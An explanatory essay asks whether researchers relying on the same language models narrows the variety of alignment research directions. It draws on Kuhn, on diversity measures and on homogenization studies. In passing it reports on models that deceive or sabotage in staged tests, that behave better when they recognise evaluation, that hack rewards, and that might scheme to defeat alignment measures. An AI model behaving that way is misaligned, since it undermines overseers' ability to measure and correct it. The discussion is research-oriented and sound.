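# Does AI-driven convergence help or harm alignment research?

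## Alignment research and why it is called preparadigmatic

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. It is needed because developers train a large language model (a neural network that learns to produce text from a vast body of human writing) rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They examine what the model does and train it further, but faults that their tests miss can remain. As systems get better at difficult work, people also find it harder to tell good answers from ones that only look good. Alignment research is part of the wider field of AI safety and is largely separate from research on AI ethics.

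Its practitioners do not agree on how to go about it. They divide into agendas, an agenda being a line of research with its own view of the problem and its own methods. Arb Research, a research consultancy, sorted a year of papers and forum posts, up to November 2025, into about 70 agendas for its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Six of them give an idea of the spread:

- Iterative alignment: correct a model's behaviour by training it on feedback about its outputs, then test and correct again.
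- Mechanistic interpretability: take a trained network apart to find which internal components carry out which computation.
- AI control: assume that the model may be working against its developers, and design procedures that get useful work out of it anyway.
- Debate: have AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, on the theory that true claims are in the end easier to argue for than false ones.
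- Agent foundations: work out in mathematics and philosophy what an agent, a goal or an abstraction is, so that one can say what aligning a very capable agent would require.
- Brain-based alignment: find the brain circuits behind human social and moral instincts, and adapt some of them for AI.

The agendas differ enormously in size. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, in the post-training teams of most AI companies (the teams that shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from text). For the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks one mathematical theory of intelligent agents covering both humans and AI, the review names three people. These figures are not directly comparable, because the lists of names are incomplete and many of the 500 may not think of themselves as alignment researchers. The review calls iterative alignment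 "leaderless and unselfconscious". Even so, the gap is so wide that better counting would be very unlikely to close it.

Outside the companies, alignment researchers work at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, at non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR, and at universities. The reviewers estimate that the field grows by about 20 per cent a year. Their list of links grew much faster, from about 300 in 2024 to about 800, partly because they looked harder. They spent around two hours on each entry and say they are specialists in almost none of the work. They also acknowledge that they mostly caught work on problems that one can already write a paper about. There are probably more agendas than the 70 they list, and the missing ones will tend to be new, unusual or hard to explain.

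### Four uses of language models

Researchers can hand a language model at least four different jobs, and each touches a different decision.

Literature search affects what a researcher reads. For example, Arb Research collected more than 3,000 links for its review and used a language model to filter them for relevance and assign them to agendas. The model's omissions were systematic, so people rechecked and reclassified the filtered links by hand. The team also asked a model to redraw the map of agendas from the papers up, but was unimpressed by the result.

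Brainstorming affects which options a researcher considers. The researcher might ask a model for project ideas, objections to a plan, or an experiment to test a hunch. Judging proposals comes later, when a funder ranks applications, a mentor chooses projects for students, or a researcher with time for only one idea picks it from a list.

The most autonomous use of AI in alignment research is the automated alignment researcher (AAR), an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses experiments by itself, making many small choices without human input. How much of the field's work such agents could take over is disputed. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, rejects the suggestion that today's models are aligned well enough for developers to hand the rest of the problem to an automated researcher. He expects alignment to need many rounds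 of AI-assisted experiments rather than a single clever idea, and he points out that companies will keep putting models to riskier uses in the meantime.

Does relying on the same few models for these jobs lead alignment researchers to choose more similar research directions? If so, does the field gain more from the extra effort on those directions than it loses by dropping others?

Convergence is a fall in the variety of directions that a group of researchers pursues. It is AI-driven when it happens because the researchers use the same or similar models, and not because they have seen the same new evidence. In many fields, a little AI-driven convergence would do no great harm, since the researchers already know what they are looking for. The worry about alignment rests on the claim that its researchers do not know this yet, a condition usually called "preparadigmatic".

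### Kuhn's pre-paradigm period

The term "preparadigmatic" goes back to Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) describes how a year among social scientists led him to his central idea. They argued openly about which problems and methods were legitimate. Astronomers, physicists and chemists normally did not, though Kuhn doubted that they had firmer answers to such questions. He attributed the difference to paradigms, which are achievements that everyone in a field recognises and that "for a time provide model problems and solutions" to those who work in it.

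A paradigm in this sense is first a concrete piece of successful science, such as Newton's *Opticks*, and only secondarily a theory or a set of rules. In the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn describes such an achievement as impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Normal science is the research these followers then do. They take the foundations for granted and work on what Kuhn calls puzzles, which are problems they can assume have a solution and for which they know the rules a solution must obey.

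The pre-paradigm period is the time before any such achievement exists. Kuhn's example is the study of light before Newton. From antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century, no single view of the nature of light was generally accepted. One school thought light was particles given off by material bodies, another thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third explained it by something the eye sends out. Each school emphasized the phenomena its theory explained best and dealt with the rest through ad hoc additions or left them for later. Since writers on optics could take nothing for granted, they each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and were fairly free to choose which observations to build on. In their books, they argued with other schools as much as they dealt with nature. Kuhn insists that they were scientists and that Newton drew on their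 findings, but he judges the sum of their work to be "something less than science". The *Opticks*, which described light as particles, gave physicists something definite to look for, and some tried to detect the pressure such particles should exert on solid bodies.

Kuhn calls his own distinction between the periods before and after a paradigm "much too schematic". He says that each of the early competing schools already has something much like a paradigm, but they don't share one.

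The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that a paradigm suggests new puzzles and ways to attack them, and serves as the standard for judging proposed solutions. Calling a field preparadigmatic therefore makes three claims that can be true or false separately, namely that its members share no statement of the problem, no methods, and no test of success.

### Do alignment researchers share a problem?

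A framing defines the problem and therefore what would count as solving it. The framings in alignment differ most over how bad things are likely to be. Arb Research's review labels most agendas with the case they are meant to address. At the hopeful end, a model's written reasoning faithfully records how it reached its answer, and dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment. In the worst case, models commonly seek power, deceive their developers without ever having practised it, and hide messages in ordinary text. The review places iterative alignment in the "average" case and lists its assumptions, including that progress is smooth, that unpractised deception is hard, and that alignment is a fairly superficial property of a model. It places control, debate and agent foundations in the worst case.

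A researcher who rejects those assumptions thinks that the 500 people in post-training are solving a different and easier problem, even if they do it well. Followers of some other agendas reject the usual statement of the problem altogether. Arb Research describes one such agenda, which would align AI to good human practices and institutions. Its adherents trace many of the classical difficulties to "a type error about human values".

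Alignment researchers do share some problems, though. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short page by the agent foundations group Dovetail, calls alignment preparadigmatic because it has no generally accepted concepts, theories and methods, but adds that researchers do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems. The 2025 review supports this. Its compilers took a list of "orthodox" alignment problems drawn up by the researcher David Dalrymple and matched most agendas to at least one of them, though the matching was their own best guess. The list includes the problems that human values are fragile and hard to specify, that a model's goals may differ from the intended ones in new situations, and that a superintelligent system can fool its supervisors. An interpretability researcher and a mathematician who studies agency can both say they work on the same problem from the list.

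They do not have a version of the entry precise enough for both to agree on what would count as a solution. Dovetail describes many of its own research problems as "deconfusion" or as finding definitions, as one would expect of people who know roughly what the problem is but cannot yet state it precisely.

### Do they share methods?

Alignment research as a whole clearly has no shared paradigm. Arb Research sorts agendas by approach into engineering, the study of behaviour, the study of a model's inner workings, and mathematics or philosophy, and training in one of these gives little preparation for another. Even the reviewers' own top-level division changed from one year to the next. In 2024 they separated control from understanding, and in 2025 they instead separated work that treats the model as a closed box from work that looks inside.

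People who think the label is out of date point to particular agendas. Interpretability and scalable oversight (how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check) each have several groups working on related questions with related tools. In scalable oversight, one group can have a weaker model supervise a stronger one and compare the result with standard training from human feedback, and another group can repeat the experiment. In interpretability, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a joint list of unsolved problems by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT, Harvard and elsewhere, who usually could not write such a list together if their field had no shared ground.

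Lee Sharkey goes further in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), arguing that interpretability never had a pre-paradigm period because it took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience. Its researchers look for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron, as Hubel and Wiesel did with living neurons in 1959. They switch off parts of a network to see what changes, as neuroscientists do by burning or cooling parts of a brain. Sharkey sees smaller paradigms, which he calls waves, within this inherited one. The first, from about 2012, showed that networks contain structure that people can interpret, but could not easily explain neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The second, from 2022, addressed this problem with sparse dictionary learning, a technique that splits a network's activity into a larger number of cleaner "features". By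 2025 that wave was in what Kuhn would call a crisis. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature, one feature could split into several when researchers used a larger dictionary, and attempts to use features for practical tasks had given mixed results.

So interpretability looks a good deal like Kuhn's normal science, including the way it breaks down, but it is unclear how much this proves. Sharkey acknowledges that computational neuroscience has not made a huge amount of progress, and that interpretability may well be preparadigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning. The essay *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* is more critical. It describes a thought experiment in which researchers apply the favourite methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely, and learn almost nothing about how it works from disabling its parts. It also describes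 an observer who sees a quantity rise when a system warms and again when two gases mix. Because the observer lacks the concept that connects the two cases, he concludes that the quantity must stand for several unrelated things.

The two essays agree more than their titles suggest. Both accept that many people share a set of methods, and both think the present methods are not good enough. A reader commenting on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* asked what researchers should do differently depending on whether the label applies. The answer makes some difference when judging the effects of convergence. Kuhn allows that a single school can be guided by something much like a paradigm while the field as a whole still has none, so shared methods inside interpretability do not show that alignment as a whole has left the pre-paradigm period. Newcomers will still find some agendas much easier to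 join than others, because those agendas have techniques to learn and problems small enough for one person to finish.

### Do they share a test of success?

The label "preparadigmatic" fits best here. Even interpretability researchers, who share a common toolkit, disagree about what the tools are for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes that the field measure its progress by empirical feedback on tasks that matter for safety. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that there are two measures of progress, one for understanding the model and one for changing what it does, and that in practice the second drives out the first. Interpretability takes extra effort, and its critics compare it with simpler methods that don't require that effort. Work then survives if it outperforms those methods, whether or not it explains anything.

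The objection has force, but the field's recent history also gives the pragmatists some support. Doubts about sparse dictionary learning had been building for some time, and by Sharkey's account the last straw was a paper on how little its features helped with practical tasks. The practical tests made it hard to ignore a weakness that people could still dispute when they judged the method by theoretical measures.

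Researchers who study deception in models have a similar difficulty. They put a model in an invented situation where lying or sabotage would benefit it, and record what it does. Critics cited by Arb Research call the scenarios "artificial and contrived" and suspect that the model is playing along with a dramatic story. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result. An experiment settles little if researchers cannot agree on what a bad result means or whether to trust a good one.

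Barak would call this too gloomy. In his 2026 essay he writes that as models became more capable, they also became more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the written specification of their intended behaviour. He adds that they are still vulnerable to adversarial attack, sometimes dishonest, and prone to reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted), and he thinks the improvement is too slow for the rising stakes. His graphs, which he labels as fake in the title, represent his intuitions. Still, his picture resembles an engineering field, in which researchers can try something and measure within a week whether it helped.

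This picture depends on models not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims of their own, as Barak himself acknowledges. He sees no very significant scheming at present, but warns that if models did become schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they already know a good deal about their situation. The measures work as tests of alignment as long as models are not trying to defeat them, and the average-case and worst-case camps disagree about whether future models will try. A worst-case researcher can accept every number in a report on specification compliance and still consider it irrelevant to her problem. No one can yet run the decisive experiment, because systems far more capable than people are not available to test, and researchers differ a great deal on how much today's models can stand in for them.

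### How a paradigm might arrive, and whether to want one

Suppose the field is preparadigmatic in the sense that matters most, which is that it lacks a common test. Two researchers have drawn opposite advice from this. John Wentworth, who works on a theory of how minds form abstractions, holds that because researchers don't share a frame, they must spend much effort explaining their own, including their tools, their agenda and the strategy behind it. These explanations spread ideas, and a paradigm can eventually grow out of them. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR on measuring what AI systems can do, thinks this misreads Kuhn. In his view, a paradigm wins when somebody uses one frame to solve a problem that every camp already considers important, not when researchers talk their way to an average of their frames. On this view, researchers should find out which problems the other camps care about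 and attack them in their own way.

Kuhn's text supports Kwa's view. It describes the endless restating of fundamentals as a drawback of the pre-paradigm period, which ends with a striking success. In Kuhn's account of electricity, one group of early eighteenth-century experimenters believed that electricity was a fluid. This idea did not explain the known attractions and repulsions well, but it led several of them to try to bottle the fluid, which produced the Leyden jar, the first device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin then explained how the jar worked. His explanation did more than any other argument to get his theory accepted in the field, although the theory still could not account for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies.

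The story also shows why someone might want a preparadigmatic field to keep an agenda that most of its members would not rank highly, a point Kwa's advice does not bring out. A fair-minded judge in 1740 who scored each school by how well it explained the known effects would have had good reason to rank the fluid theorists low. Yet their one-sided belief led them to try an experiment that Kuhn thinks a casual explorer might never have tried. This is a single case, which Kuhn chose knowing how it ended, and history has surely forgotten many schools whose odd beliefs led nowhere.

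Kwa's advice also depends on results that every camp can recognize as successes, and alignment may not have them. Early electrical researchers of every school could see a Leyden jar give a shock. In alignment, a method that makes today's models more honest will impress researchers who expect future models to be much the same, but the others will withhold judgment.

Other researchers doubt that Kuhn is the right guide. He wrote mainly about sciences that aim at discovery, in which people without a paradigm may disagree about what counts as progress. Alignment aims to produce a capable AI system that is safe to use, and on this view its researchers agree well enough on that goal but argue about how to reach it, which makes the Apollo programme a better model than optics. They also argue that Kuhn's scheme has little systematic evidence beyond the cases in his book, and that a future theory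 of AI agents will probably be as untidy as biology, so it is a mistake to wait for a unifying theory like Newton's.

Kuhn would have agreed with part of this. He says that a first paradigm turns a loose group into a profession, with its own journals and societies, but he makes an exception for medicine, technology and law, which exist to serve a need outside themselves. In the chapter *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving* he remarks that the most pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution. He adds that a paradigm can even cut a community off from socially important problems that its members cannot put in the form of a puzzle. A physicist can leave such a problem to somebody else, but alignment research exists because of one, and a paradigm that left it out would serve the field badly, however much good normal science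 it produced.

The comparison with engineering is fair for the models that companies sell today, and it probably best describes what most of the 500 people in post-training do. It is weaker for systems more capable than people. The engineers of the Apollo programme agreed on their goal and on how to tell whether they had reached it. They could see whether the astronauts came back, and long before that they ran engines on test stands and flew capsules without a crew. Alignment researchers who agree that they want a safe superintelligent system have not agreed on which observations, made beforehand, would show that they had one.

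The less researchers agree on tests of success, the harder it is to know which direction deserves more people. A funder who can pay for ten more researchers might have to choose between post-training and the learning-theoretic agenda with its three names. If the field had a common test, she could compare what each group had solved and how quickly. Without one, she can learn something about the first group from measures of specification compliance, but nothing about the second, whose members would reply that the measures leave out the hard part. She has to rely on her own judgement or that of experienced researchers, who often disagree about the same proposal. She could also ask a language model, which would readily rank the two directions but has no agreed test to apply either.

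## What counts as convergence and how it is measured

If many funders and researchers ask the same model for such a ranking and follow it, their choices will begin to converge. Detecting this requires measuring how varied their choices were before and after. In *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019), van Dam divides diversity into three parts. Variety is the number of types, balance is how evenly the members are spread over them, and disparity is how much the types differ. So a field can converge when an agenda dies out, when people crowd into one agenda while the others survive, or when separately named agendas become more alike.

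Entropy measures variety and balance together. Its formula is

H = −Σ p log2 p

where p is the share of researchers who work on a direction, and the sum runs over all the directions. Take eight researchers spread evenly over four directions. Each direction has a share of 1/4, and log2(1/4) is −2, so each contributes 0.5 and the total is 2 bits. (Two yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which of the four directions a given researcher works on.) Now suppose that one researcher leaves each of three directions and joins the fourth, which makes the split 5-1-1-1. The large direction contributes 5/8 × 0.68, or about 0.42, and each small one contributes 1/8 × 3, or 0.375. The total is about 1.55 bits.

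Since bits are hard to picture, ecologists convert entropy into an "effective number" of types, which is 2 to the power H. The even field has an effective number of 4. The lopsided one has an effective number of about 2.9, so it is as diverse as a field with 2.9 equally popular directions. Like a count, the effective number doubles when two equally diverse fields with no direction in common merge.

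This effective number is one of the Hill numbers, which differ in how much rare types affect them. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of the subject, describes the parameter q that controls this. At q = 0 the Hill number is the count of types, so the 5-1-1-1 field still scores 4. Entropy corresponds to q = 1, and at higher values of q rare types have even less effect.

The choice of measure matters a great deal for unusual agendas. In a field made up only of the 500 people whom Arb Research counts in iterative alignment and the three it names in the learning-theoretic agenda, the entropy version gives an effective number of agendas of about 1.04. If the three gave up, it would fall to 1, too small a change to notice in real data, although the field would have lost one of its two agendas. A simple count of surviving agendas is cruder, but it would fall from two to one.

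### Evidence or a shared source

The fall from 2 bits to 1.55 is the same whatever made the three researchers move. Imagine two fields that both start with two people in each of four directions and end with five in one direction and one in each of the others. In the first field, a researcher publishes a technique that catches a fault planted in a model when other techniques miss it. Three people from other directions rerun the experiment on their own models, get the same result and switch. In the second field, nobody has published anything new. Three people who are unsure what to do next ask the same language model which direction is most promising, get the same answer for much the same reasons, and switch to it.

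Convergence is evidence-led in the field with the experiment and source-led in the field with the chatbot. Evidence-led agreement gives more reason to believe the shared view, because each of the three who reran the experiment could have got a different result, which makes their work three separate checks. The three who asked the chatbot all relied on the same opinion, and nothing they did would have revealed an error in it.

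In principle, one can separate the two by holding the evidence fixed and changing the source. The researchers who reran the experiment would have converged no matter where they had heard about it, but those who asked the chatbot might have diverged if each had used a different model. An experiment on story writing comes close to this test. Doshi and Hauser had found that plot ideas from AI improved people's stories but made them more alike. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the study with plots that a model wrote in ten different personas, and the stories were as varied as those written without AI help. This suggests that the stories in the first study were alike because everyone was given similar input. However, no evidence could have shown that one plot was correct, so evidence was never very likely to explain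 the similarity.

Chess is harder to classify. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that Riedl and Bogert examined 52,000 players who used AI analysis tools. The players improved, but they also converged on similar openings. They had consulted similar sources, but their wins and losses tested the advice, so evidence probably drove part of the convergence. A language model may also pass on evidence, by recommending a direction because its training data contained good experiments on it. Convergence can therefore come partly from evidence and partly from a shared source, and it is useful to ask how much the recommendation would change if a different model had the same evidence. If the evidence is strong, any competent model will give the same answer. Alignment researchers have no agreed measure of success comparable to winning a game, so a model's own biases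 can have more influence on the directions they choose.

Scientists can also converge without a chatbot advising them or anyone showing that the questions they converge on are better. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, searched 41.3 million natural science papers for those that used AI methods, mostly conventional machine learning. These papers covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than the others and had lower entropy. The likeliest cause the researchers found was that AI tools work where data are plentiful, so scientists used them on those topics. The figure compares AI papers with the rest, and AI papers were only 0.75 per cent of the total, so it does not measure how much science as a whole has narrowed.

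### Five things that can converge

Researchers can grow alike in several respects, and any one of these can happen without the rest. Here are some imagined examples from alignment:

- Wording: proposals on agent foundations, control and debate all come back from a model's editing with the same phrases and the same order of sections, while the projects stay as different as before.
- Topic: several teams take up deception in models, but one looks for signs of it inside the network, another stages situations in which lying pays, and another tries to define it mathematically.
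- Method: researchers who study flattery, memorised text and hidden goals all use sparse dictionary learning, because a model suggested it to each of them and wrote the code.
- Framing: an interpretability team and a post-training team both come to see alignment as the job of finding and correcting faults in today's models, though neither changes its topic or its tools.
- Mistakes: people in several agendas accept the same false claim, for instance that a certain test reliably shows when a model knows it is being evaluated, and build unrelated projects on it.

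Some evidence suggests that wording can converge without meaning converging. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about as many by language models on the same topics. On one kind of effective number, the two sets were similarly diverse in meaning (89.0 for people and 83.8 for models), but the models' essays were much less diverse in style (1.57, against 3.3 for people). Rios-Sialer (2026) points out in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that a model can also use a wide vocabulary and still convey essentially the same meaning each time.

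Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured convergence of topic in a small pilot, reported in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*. They gave a model the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers and asked it for one research direction for each. It produced 22 distinct ideas. The repeats went to two pairs of researchers, each pair within one subfield, and all four suggestions concerned measuring uncertainty in clinical image analysis. Each suggestion was plausible for the person who received it, so none of the four would have had reason to suspect a repeat.

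### Individual breadth and collective diversity

Someone who uses a language model to explore the literature will often learn about more directions, but that doesn't necessarily make the field more diverse. Van Dam explains why with a forest that ecologists sample in plots. The diversity of the whole forest equals the average diversity within a plot multiplied by the diversity between plots. If every plot contains the same species, the between-plot figure is 1, and the forest is no more diverse than any single plot.

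The same measures apply to research if researchers replace plots and research directions replace species. At first, each of eight researchers knows and pursues one of four directions, with two researchers on each. Individual breadth is 1, the between-researcher figure is 4, and the field's diversity is 4. Then all eight consult a model and start to divide their time equally between the same two directions. Individual breadth doubles to 2, but the between-researcher figure falls to 1 and the field's diversity halves to 2.

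Economists encountered this pattern in online shops. A recommender system that relies on past sales cannot suggest products with little sales history, even if they would suit a customer well. The simulations in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* showed that such a system could lead each customer to buy a wider range of products while total sales became more concentrated, because customers tended to discover the same new products.

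Diversity can also fall for individuals while rising across the group. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) describes a randomised experiment on Spotify in which some users got podcast recommendations based on their own music history and others got podcasts that were popular in their demographic group. Personalised recommendations reduced the average user's diversity by 11.51 per cent and raised aggregate diversity by 5.96 per cent. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024), more than 800 people saw ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants. High exposure to the AI ideas increased collective diversity but did not make individual ideas more creative. AI advice therefore need not make a group less diverse, and its effect depends largely on whether everyone gets the same advice.

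Even the gain in breadth may not last. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners whose choices fed back into the recommender's training data. When the researchers fixed how often users followed recommendations, individual diversity fell over time with every recommender they tried. Comparing only end results could make users who followed recommendations more often seem to have broader tastes. The decline may be weaker in research, because researchers can invent new directions, while the simulated users could only choose from an existing catalogue.

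Many studies that contrast individual gains with collective losses measure the individual gains by something other than breadth of ideas. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that people produce better work with less effort, but that collective diversity falls as more of them adopt the same AI agent. Both results give individuals a reason to keep using the tools, but neither shows that anyone's ideas became broader.

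### How the measures go wrong

The entropy figures above all depend on what counts as one direction. Suppose the five people who share a direction in the 5-1-1-1 field all work on interpretability, three to understand models and two to change how models behave. A reviewer who treats these as separate directions gets a 3-2-1-1-1 split, with an entropy of about 2.16 bits and an effective number of about 4.5. The field now looks more diverse than the one with four equal directions, though nobody has changed what they do. A broad category can also hide a real change. If the two who want to change behaviour adopt the other three's view of the problem, a reviewer with a single "interpretability" category will record no change.

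This happens because Hill numbers treat any two categories as completely different, a limitation that *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) discusses. One remedy is to weight each pair of categories by how dissimilar they are, but Van Dam shows that this can still miss an important difference. In his example, three industries each employ three occupations, and any two industries share exactly one. The pairwise scores are the same whether all three industries share the same occupation or each pair shares a different one. His own measure gives a higher diversity score in the first case, because the industries employ more occupations in total.

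The same comparison applies to research if agendas take the place of industries and their assumptions take the place of occupations. In a field where all three agendas share one assumption, they all fail if it is false. In a field where each pair shares a different assumption, a single false assumption leaves at least one agenda standing. For someone worried about shared mistakes, even van Dam's improved measure therefore ranks the two fields in the wrong order.

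Instead of sorting texts into categories, a reviewer could use software to compare them. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and the reviewer measures the distance between the lists. But these distances reflect style as well as content. Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's retellings of one bus journey in 73 different styles, which they had a language model rewrite in a single style. In English, six of the twelve embedding models placed the 73 styles significantly closer together than the uniform versions, when they should have been further apart. Topic had a stronger and more consistent effect than style. Still, if researchers start using a model to polish their proposals, an embedding measure might show the field narrowing or spreading out even though nobody's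 ideas have changed.

The choice of formula also affects the result. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences with controlled levels of diversity and tested whether 21 measures ranked the sets correctly. The most popular measure, the average distance between pairs of texts, did worse than several others, and its performance varied with the embedding model. An average can also hide a few near-duplicates among many unrelated texts. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing research directions for 95 researchers. A simple word-matching method gave the lower average similarity (0.288 against 0.294), but their own method gave the lower similarity between each direction and its nearest neighbour (0.608 against 0.619). *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) uses a set of measures chosen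 in advance, on the grounds that no single one captures the diversity of a text.

### Convergence on a framing

For a field without agreed framings, source-led convergence on a framing is the most serious kind. If researchers crowd into a topic for bad reasons, disappointing results will probably drive some of them out. A framing is harder to escape because researchers use it to judge which results are disappointing. If nearly everyone came to see alignment as correcting faults in today's models, falling fault rates would look like steady success, and few people would be left to object that those rates may reveal little about systems that try to defeat the tests. Agreement on a framing is not bad in itself, since it is part of what a paradigm provides. But in Kuhn's account a field reaches that agreement through a striking success, and a shared chatbot could produce it without such a success.

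Convergence in framing is the hardest kind to count. Researchers often leave their framing unstated, and two proposals can use the same vocabulary while disagreeing about what would solve the problem, so text similarity is a poor guide. Sorting proposals into categories is no easier. Rios-Sialer observes that two outputs can be the same through one lens and different through another, and asks those concerned to say which differences matter to them. Alignment camps disagree about exactly that. A worst-case researcher might group post-training with most behavioural tests, because both rely on models not scheming, while the people who do that work would see two separate agendas. A language model can't serve as a neutral judge either, because it might sort the field by the same framing whose spread one wants to detect.

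A more promising method would be to ask researchers which result would convince them that the problem was solved, have members of rival camps group the answers, and repeat this every year or two. It would be slow, and the camps would sometimes group the answers differently, but their disagreements would at least show where a single category contained two framings.

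## How shared language models make ideas alike

A chatbot can send three researchers in the same direction only if it gives them much the same answer in separate conversations. This happens more often than one might expect, given that chatbots pick their words partly at random. Both how developers train the models and how people use them contribute to this similarity.

### From millions of writers to one typical answer

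A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Millions of people with different knowledge and beliefs wrote that text, but the model learns the patterns of the whole collection rather than each writer's separately. If a user asks an open question and says nothing about themselves, the most likely answer is one that many of those writers could have given. Models from different companies probably learn from much of the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares the legal judgments of AI models with people's, lists shared web collections such as Common Crawl, similar network designs and similar training methods as likely reasons why the models answer alike.

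Developers then ask raters to compare answers, and train the model to be more likely to give the kind of answers the raters prefer. Raters tend to like what is familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports a finding by Zhang and colleagues that, among equally correct answers, raters tend to favour those the model was already more likely to give. Collecting more ratings does not remove this bias, because even a perfect record of raters' preferences would contain it.

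Much of the variety seems to disappear at this stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu, who found that training on example answers preserved variety and training on preferences reduced it. After preference training, all the sampled answers meant the same thing for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in a standard test of truthfulness. Example answers can cause repetition too. Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data for its later training. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that training on examples can leave answers either too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

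The model chooses each answer at random, according to the answers' probabilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model recommends four research directions with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent before preference training, and 70, 20, 8 and 2 per cent after it. The chance that two researchers who ask separately get the same recommendation rises from 30 to about 54 per cent. The chance that at least one of eight researchers gets the least likely direction falls from 57 to 15 per cent.

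### Where a session starts and how it continues

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, trace the similarity of language models' ideas to two causes. One is that models lack "knowledge partitioning". Each person knows a different small part of what humanity knows, so people start looking for ideas in different places. Asked for a new fitness product, a birdwatcher might propose an app that plans hikes around bird migration, and a sedentary software engineer might propose one that turns workouts into a game. A model's training text covers both interests, but every new session starts from the same mixture of knowledge.

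The other cause is fixation, in which early ideas restrict later ones. A model generates each word based on the text already in the conversation. If its first idea is a smart device that tracks progress, its later ideas are likely to involve more sensors and tracking. People fixate too, so fixation alone does not necessarily make a model's ideas less varied than a person's.

To separate the two, Deng and colleagues asked 99 people and 99 sessions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for ten fitness product ideas each, one at a time. They classified every idea by the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. These three groups contained 28 categories, which allow 810 combinations of one category from each group. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations and the model's covered 89.

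Fixation does not explain that gap, because people and the model added new categories at practically the same rate over the ten ideas, about one per idea out of a possible three. But the model's first ideas were much less varied, covering 8.7 categories on average in random groups of ten, compared with 14.3 for people's first ideas. Within a session, the model explored about as widely as one person does. The gap arose because its 99 sessions differed less from one another than different people do.

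This narrowness seems to persist in newer models. First ideas from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2026, covered only 4.2 categories, where ten identical ideas would cover 3. The researchers suspect that training for reliability and instruction-following concentrates a model on a few likely starting points, though they did not test that explanation. A language model classified the ideas, but the ranking of the conditions stayed the same when the researchers repeated the classification with a model from another company.

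### Would models from different companies help?

If all sessions of one model start in much the same place, using different models might recover some variety, but probably not much. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, and measured how similar the answers were with an embedding model. They give detailed results for 25 models. On their scale, randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair.

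One of the requests was for a metaphor about time. The 1,250 answers formed two visible clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

Jiang and colleagues do not establish the cause, which could be shared training data, similar preference training, or text by one model ending up in the training data of another. Their other experiment suggests a further possibility. They had 25 people rate each answer and compared the ratings with scores from reward models, the programs that developers use to score answers automatically during training. The ratings and scores agreed less well on answers that people considered about equally good. If a reward model scores one of several equally good answers well above the others, it will push the trained model towards that answer.

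Fifty people writing metaphors about time would also repeat each other, so these scores alone cannot show how much more alike the models are. To compare models with people, Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. Their main analysis used only seven of the models, each from a different developer. In one test, participants listed unusual uses for everyday objects such as a fork. The average distance between two people's lists was 0.738, compared with 0.459 between two models' lists. The other two tests showed gaps in the same direction. Yet the models' individual answers were about as original as people's (0.711 against 0.696 on the uses test), so a user who sees only one list cannot tell that the models' lists are alike.

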